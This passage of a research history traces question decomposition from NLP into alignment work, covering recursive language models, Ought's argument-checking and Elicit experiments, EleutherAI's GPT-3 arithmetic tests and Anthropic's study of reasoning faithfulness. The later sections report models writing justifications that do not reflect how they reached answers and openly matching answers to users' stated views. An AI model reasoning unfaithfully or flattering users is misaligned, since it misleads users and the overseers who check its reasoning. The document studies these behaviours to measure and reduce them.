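The first level of calls helped both models. Further levels helped GPT-5 on Pairs but made Qwen3-Coder worse, because it often wrote faulty code and each level multiplied the failures. OOLONG has only 50 tasks and Pairs only 20, so GPT-5's rise from 56 to 58 on OOLONG amounts to about one task. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and much higher costs.

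It is still hard for these systems to split a problem well. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model and 65.6% when the prompt also included hints on how to decompose the problems. Without the hints, its score on the mathematical problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in 2022, when a model solved nearly all GSM8K problems if given correct decompositions.

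Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 1,000 recorded runs of a larger one, which improved the smaller model's results by a median of 28%. They call this distillation, but the smaller model learned to split problems and call helpers, whereas distillation in amplification trains a model to answer without them. They discarded runs that scored zero on the benchmark, so their method relied on known answers.

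Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a simpler version with two commands. *Call* pauses the current text and starts a new one that contains only the sub-problem. *Return* deletes the new text and passes its answer back. The paused texts form a stack, and the model reads only the one on top. If the model can read a text of length S(n) for an input of length n, with S(n) at least n, they prove that

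TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with texts of roughly length S(n), with no limit on depth or total writing. In the paper's construction, a computation of T steps needs texts only as long as the input plus a multiple of log T. A million steps would add some multiple of 20 tokens, whereas an ordinary chain of thought would need a text about as long as the computation.

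This formally answers a question much like Ought's, about which problems remain unsolvable however deep the decomposition goes. It applies to problems for which an algorithm exists, and it does not guarantee that a model will find the right split. The recursion may also have to be exponentially deep, with many repeated calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adopts the same design, in which each sub-problem gets its own context and returns only its answer.

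These systems have the recursion and isolation of HCH, but their developers give a different reason for both: a model can read only so much text at once. Yang and colleagues name several earlier and concurrent systems with similar ideas, including THREAD, in which a model starts copies of itself for sub-tasks. Zhang and colleagues also list THREAD, along with ReDel, Context Folding and ViperGPT. Khattab had co-written a paper on multi-hop question answering, so the team had its own link to NLP research on such questions.

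*Recursive Language Models* cites neither decomposed prompting nor the amplification paper. It does cite a 2021 OpenAI paper, co-written by Christiano, on summarising books piece by piece with human feedback, but only in passing, as a method that works for only one task. Zhang and colleagues therefore knew of at least one recursive method that Christiano had worked on, but they contrast their system with it and do not name it as a source.

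## Question decomposition by alignment researchers: what Ought, EleutherAI and Anthropic took from NLP

NLP could also have influenced alignment research. The amplification paper cites no NLP work on splitting questions, and Ought at first ran its experiments with people instead of language models. When alignment researchers started building systems out of language models, they needed prompts, test questions and search tools, which NLP researchers had already developed.

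### People who each judged one step of an argument

Ought's early software let people split questions into trees of smaller ones. Ought lists Patchwork, a command-line program, and Mosaic, a prototype web application that supported pointers. A pointer is a reference to a text too long to fit into a question, such as a book. Ought also explored factored cognition through Relay Programming, an experiment in which people collaborated on programming puzzles.

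A later experiment reversed the task. Instead of splitting a question to find the answer, people checked an argument that someone else had already split. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether judges who each saw one small part of an argument could together tell if its conclusion was true:

1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
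2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. The expert did this for false claims too.
3. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.
4. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps. The judge estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the subclaims, or how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations.

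At least four judges rated each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a threshold of 50%. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

This rule makes it hard for false claims to pass, but it also rejects many true ones. As a rough illustration, if judges passed each sound step 85% of the time, they would pass a sound four-step argument only about 52% of the time.

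Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations. At depth 2, the argument included subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps.

| Depth | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| 1 | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 91% | 69% |

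These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 was only 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that the method could detect some bad arguments but was brittle, and Ought could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

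Some errors came from judging quotations in isolation. One false claim described the activists in a film as high-school students. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little reason to reject the claim.

Min and colleagues had run into a similar problem with DecompRC's sub-questions and suggested supplying the original question. Ought instead kept the judges isolated and proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals that could include explanations. Ought compared its method with debate, another proposal from alignment research, and cited no NLP work on splitting questions.

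### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research collective known for its open language models, tested factored cognition on GPT-3. It chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it and because a program can generate and check the problems.

In the first test, GPT-3 had to work out expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Ten worked examples in the prompt showed how to do this from the inside out:

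(9 + −2 × 7) × 6 → (9 + −14) × 6 → −5 × 6 → −30

EleutherAI compared this with a direct prompt, whose examples gave only the final answers. Writing out the steps also makes the text longer, which gives the model more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra length alone was enough, EleutherAI ran a third version that padded the direct prompt with spaces. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and depth is the number of levels of nesting.

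| Depth | With steps | Direct answer | Direct answer, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 13.90 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 1.45 |

The padding did not help, so the benefit came from what the steps contained. Accuracy still fell quickly with depth, partly because GPT-3 made mistakes with the brackets. The share of badly formed answers rose from 4.5% at depth 1 to 46.25% at depth 3.

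GPT-3 wrote all these steps in one text, with the whole problem in its context throughout, so the method is close to chain-of-thought prompting. It tests whether a problem can be solved in small steps, but not whether isolated workers could solve it.

The second test came closer to factored cognition. Its problems used functions defined in terms of one another, so that calculating one value of h required two values of g, and each of those required two values of f. GPT-3 was given one prompt to identify the values it needed first and another to combine them. Accuracy with decomposition was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0.0% for direct answers.

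The example prompts that EleutherAI published for this test contain mistakes. One prompt gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. If GPT-3 received the prompts in this form, the mistakes may have lowered its scores.

Splitting did not help on MathQA, a dataset of maths word problems with five answer choices each. GPT-3 answered at most 22.48% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suggested that the dataset's worked solutions were messy and left out important steps, such as recognising that distance equals speed times time. Zhou and colleagues later found the same kind of difficulty with GSM8K.

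EleutherAI tested a question from alignment research using materials from work on language models. It used MathQA, an existing dataset, and checked its simplest results against an arithmetic test in the GPT-3 paper.

### The Factored Cognition Primer: one recipe at any depth

Ought turned to language models as well. In September 2022 it released a Python library for programs that make many calls to a model, along with a tutorial. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, call these programs recipes. One recipe implements recursive question answering. If M is the language model, D(q) the list of sub-questions it writes for a question q, and d the depth, the recipe computes

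A₀(q) = M(q)

A_d(q) = M(q, {(s, A_(d−1)(s)) : s in D(q)})

At depth 0, the model just answers the question. At depth 1, it writes sub-questions, answers each one, and answers the original question with those answers in its prompt. At depth 2, it also splits the sub-questions. If it writes five sub-questions each time it splits a question, the recipe makes one call at depth 0, seven at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3. The recipe has no training step, so it doesn't use distillation, which was meant to avoid this growth.

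The prompt asks for two to five sub-questions that make sense without the original question. For "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", GPT-3 asked what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and what its benefits and side effects are. The final answers changed with depth:

| Depth | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. |
| 1 | The evidence is mixed. Some studies found better memory and reaction time, and others found no effect. |
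| 2 | The evidence is inconclusive. Some studies found a benefit in healthy adults, and others found none. |

The deeper answers are more cautious, but the tutorial does not score them, and one example cannot show that splitting the question made them better. The sub-question about how creatine affects cognition restates the original question. In one run, its answer already mentioned the mixed evidence on memory and reaction time, so the final answer may have improved because GPT-3 answered the same question twice.

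This recipe has both the recursion and the isolation of factored cognition, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues do not treat isolation as a fixed rule. In one exercise, they ask readers to change the recipe so that the model also sees the questions higher up in the tree. In another, the model chooses each sub-question after reading the earlier answers, as in the 2018 amplification scheme.

The tutorial also uses ideas and data from NLP. It introduces chain-of-thought prompting in an exercise, and it uses a problem from GSM8K to show how a model can check a solution step by step. The solution was correct, but GPT-3 gave its four steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18. Checking more steps can therefore make a correct solution look less likely to be right. Ought's human judges had faced much the same problem with long arguments.

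Ought's chapter on recursion lists the ONUS paper among its references, and the chapter's recipe, like ONUS, generates all the sub-questions before answering any. Stuhlmüller and colleagues do not credit ONUS for this order. The advantage they mention is speed, because the model can answer the sub-questions in parallel. The reference shows that they considered ONUS relevant, but it is weak evidence that they copied its design.

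### Iterated decomposition: repairing the step that fails

Ought also used decomposition in Elicit, its research assistant, which answers questions about academic papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they developed recipes for it:

1. Start with a simple split, such as finding the relevant paragraph and then answering from it.
2. Run the recipe on examples with known answers.
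3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, look through a record of the model calls to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step by splitting it further, rewriting its prompt or giving it more context.

They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the recipe works well enough or they run out of time or money. Unlike in amplification, a programmer designs one recipe for a whole class of questions, and the procedure relies on known answers.

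They tested the procedure on reports of randomised controlled trials, and then on QASPER, a dataset of questions about NLP papers. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, in which a ranking program picked one paragraph and text-davinci-002 answered from it. In the table, a trial arm is a group of participants who receive the same treatment, and adherence is how well they follow it. All figures are percentages of correct answers on new examples.

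| Task | Number of answers | Baseline | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| What were the trial arms? | 50 | 55 | 86 |
| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38 | 69 |

The placebo recipe had the most elaborate decomposition. It identified the trial arms, checked whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and separately checked every paragraph for a mention of a placebo. Almost all the improvement in detecting placebos came from checking every paragraph, according to the record of model calls. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on this task, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

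The recipe for the other tasks relied on better searching and better examples. To rank a paragraph, Reppert and colleagues measured how readily the model would reply that the paragraph does not mention the answer. If this reply consists of the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the score is

exp((1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, a three-token reply would score about 0.87, which suggests an irrelevant paragraph. With 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 it would score about 0.39, and the paragraph is more likely to be useful.

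On QASPER, this ranking raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding worked examples to the answering prompt raised it to 69%. Neither step split the question into sub-questions, and Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their recipes mostly helped the model use long documents. The results therefore reveal little about splitting questions, but they fit the experiments with Break and ONUS, in which decomposition helped mainly by finding evidence.

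### What Ought cited from NLP

Reppert and colleagues write that engineered multi-step pipelines have long been "a staple of NLP", and do not present them as an invention of alignment research. They were concerned that such systems would lose their advantage as models improved, and that developers would then train models only on final results, without checking how the models reached them.

Their literature review covers both fields under the heading of process supervision, their term for methods that use reasoning steps people can understand. They cite NLP papers on decomposition for several purposes:

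- They cite *Decomposed Prompting* as a study of decomposition in general, in which a model passes sub-tasks to specialised handlers.
- They cite the self-ask paper for the term "compositionality gap", for its estimate of about 40%, and for the finding that follow-up questions narrow the gap more than chain of thought does.
- They group four papers as work on splitting questions into sub-questions, often under the name of multi-hop question answering. One is *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua and colleagues, 2022).
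- They cite two systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, one by Trivedi and colleagues and one by Khattab and colleagues.
- They cite *Selection-Inference* (Creswell and colleagues, 2022) for alternating between choosing facts and drawing a conclusion from them.

These citations show that Ought followed NLP research closely. *Decomposed Prompting* was only three months old. But Reppert and colleagues use the list to show that practical tools and workflows were missing, and they do not name any of these papers as the source of their own recipes.

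The clearest borrowings from NLP were components of the recipes. They included the baseline's ranking program and a method for fine-tuning classifiers on few examples. Reppert and colleagues also write that a 2021 paper by Choi and colleagues "inspired" their decontextualisation step, which inserts missing context in square brackets so that a paragraph makes sense by itself.

A paragraph read in isolation may mention "the second group" without explaining who was in it, a problem that decontextualisation addresses. When the researchers added the technique to the new ranking method, accuracy rose from 55% to 65% for listing experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% for trial arms and from 61% to 54% for adherence.

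They thank Christiano and Evans for help with decomposition itself. They also thank Perez for feedback, but cite neither ONUS nor least-to-most prompting. A few months earlier, three of them, Reppert, Stebbing and Stuhlmüller, had co-written the primer that listed ONUS, so the missing citation does not mean that they were unaware of it.

### Answering each sub-question in a separate context

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combined the two literatures more directly. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted people to be able to check how a model reaches its answers. This only works if the model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. A model might instead decide on an answer first and then write a plausible justification.

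They compared ordinary chain of thought with two forms of question decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and sub-answers in turn, all in one text. This is much like self-ask, although the paper does not cite it. The other form, factored decomposition, works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and lists sub-questions. Some may refer to answers it does not have yet.
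2. A program sends each sub-question that is ready to the model in a new context, which contains instructions and examples but not the original question or the other sub-questions.
3. The model receives the sub-answers and updates its list, inserting answers where needed and removing sub-questions it no longer needs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. In the recomposition step, the model reads the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and chooses the final answer.

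For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed. It answers the two questions in separate contexts, getting 1996 and 2004, and then answers yes to the original question.

The tests used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. The HotpotQA questions were all yes-or-no. StrategyQA questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, have implied reasoning steps. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3 and was further trained with human feedback. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent. All the methods used the same 14 example questions.

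| Dataset | Examples without reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions hardly changed accuracy, but answering them separately lowered it by almost four points on average. The model sometimes generated a sub-question that made no sense without its context, then repeated it without fixing it. The researchers had already adjusted the prompt to reduce such failures.

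Radhakrishnan and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because they expected isolation to make the reasoning more faithful. Factored decomposition therefore differs from the NLP systems that isolated a reader only because it could not take in more text, and from decomposed prompting, where separate prompts improved accuracy.

### How Anthropic measured faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe a language model's true reasoning, so the researchers tested how its answers changed when they altered its written reasoning or the prompt.

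In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The score is the average gap between this rate of agreement and 100%. Suppose the model gives the same answer 70% of the time with no reasoning, 85% with half of it and 100% with all of it. The gaps are 30, 15 and 0 points, so the score is 15 points. A higher score suggests that the model depends more on the reasoning.

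In the corruption test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue the reasoning from there, then counted how often the final answer changed.

The remaining tests added a misleading hint to the prompt. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". These hints essentially never appeared in the model's stated reasoning, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside that reasoning had affected the answer.

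| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: average gap, in points | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption: answers changed | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Wrong answer suggested: accuracy lost, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Every example answer is "A": accuracy lost, in points | 1.2 | 2.8 | none (gained 2.1) |

The middle column shows the effect of splitting a question without isolating its parts. In the corruption test, splitting alone raises the figure from 9.6% to 28.7%, and isolation adds only about five points. In the truncation test and the test with a suggested answer, nearly all the benefit appears only when the parts are isolated. Splitting alone even makes the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

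In the suggestion test, factored decomposition has the model answer sub-questions in new contexts that do not include the user's suggestion. The suggestion reappears during recomposition, which may be why the method still lost 9.2 points.

Isolation can also remove information without making the reasoning more faithful. In another experiment, users described their own views before asking for the model's opinion. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of answers disagreed with the user, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about 50% of the time. But the model openly matched its answers to the user's views, and it probably did so less often under factored decomposition because the sub-questions left those views out. The researchers therefore did not count this result as evidence of faithfulness.

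The corruption test can also mislead, because a model could notice the inserted mistake, correct it in the next step and reach its original answer. The test would count this as ignoring the reasoning, even though the model wrote out the correction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rely on agreement between several tests for this kind of reason, but they tested only one model.

### The sources Anthropic named, and Perez's role

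When they introduce their two decomposition methods, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite two NLP papers for the idea of splitting a question and using the sub-answers. One is the 2021 paper that introduced StrategyQA, written by a team that included Geva and Berant, who also worked on Break, and Khot and Khashabi, who also worked on ModularQA. The other is *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (Patel and colleagues, 2022). Because these citations support the description of the method, they are good evidence that NLP influenced it.

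The review of earlier work covers more of the NLP literature. It lists Watson, DecompRC and ONUS among systems that split multi-hop questions, and names least-to-most prompting as a similar method. It calls Successive Prompting "a less flexible version of factored decomposition". The paper does not cite Break or decomposed prompting, although decomposed prompting also answers sub-questions in separate contexts.

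The same paragraph cites the amplification paper, Stuhlmüller's account of factored cognition, Ought's primer and *Iterated Decomposition*. The name "factored decomposition" and the interest in checking a model's reasoning fit this second group of sources. Ought had originally wanted isolation to make thinking easier to imitate, though, and using it to hide misleading hints from the model was new.

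Ethan Perez, the first author of the ONUS paper, is the last author of this one. According to its list of contributions, he "scoped out the project direction", gave feedback throughout and helped revise the text, while Radhakrishnan led the project and ran nearly all the experiments. Perez had taken up question decomposition in NLP partly because of amplification, and three years after ONUS he was directing an alignment project that used decomposition. He is the most direct personal link between the NLP and alignment literatures, although the list does not record who first suggested splitting questions.
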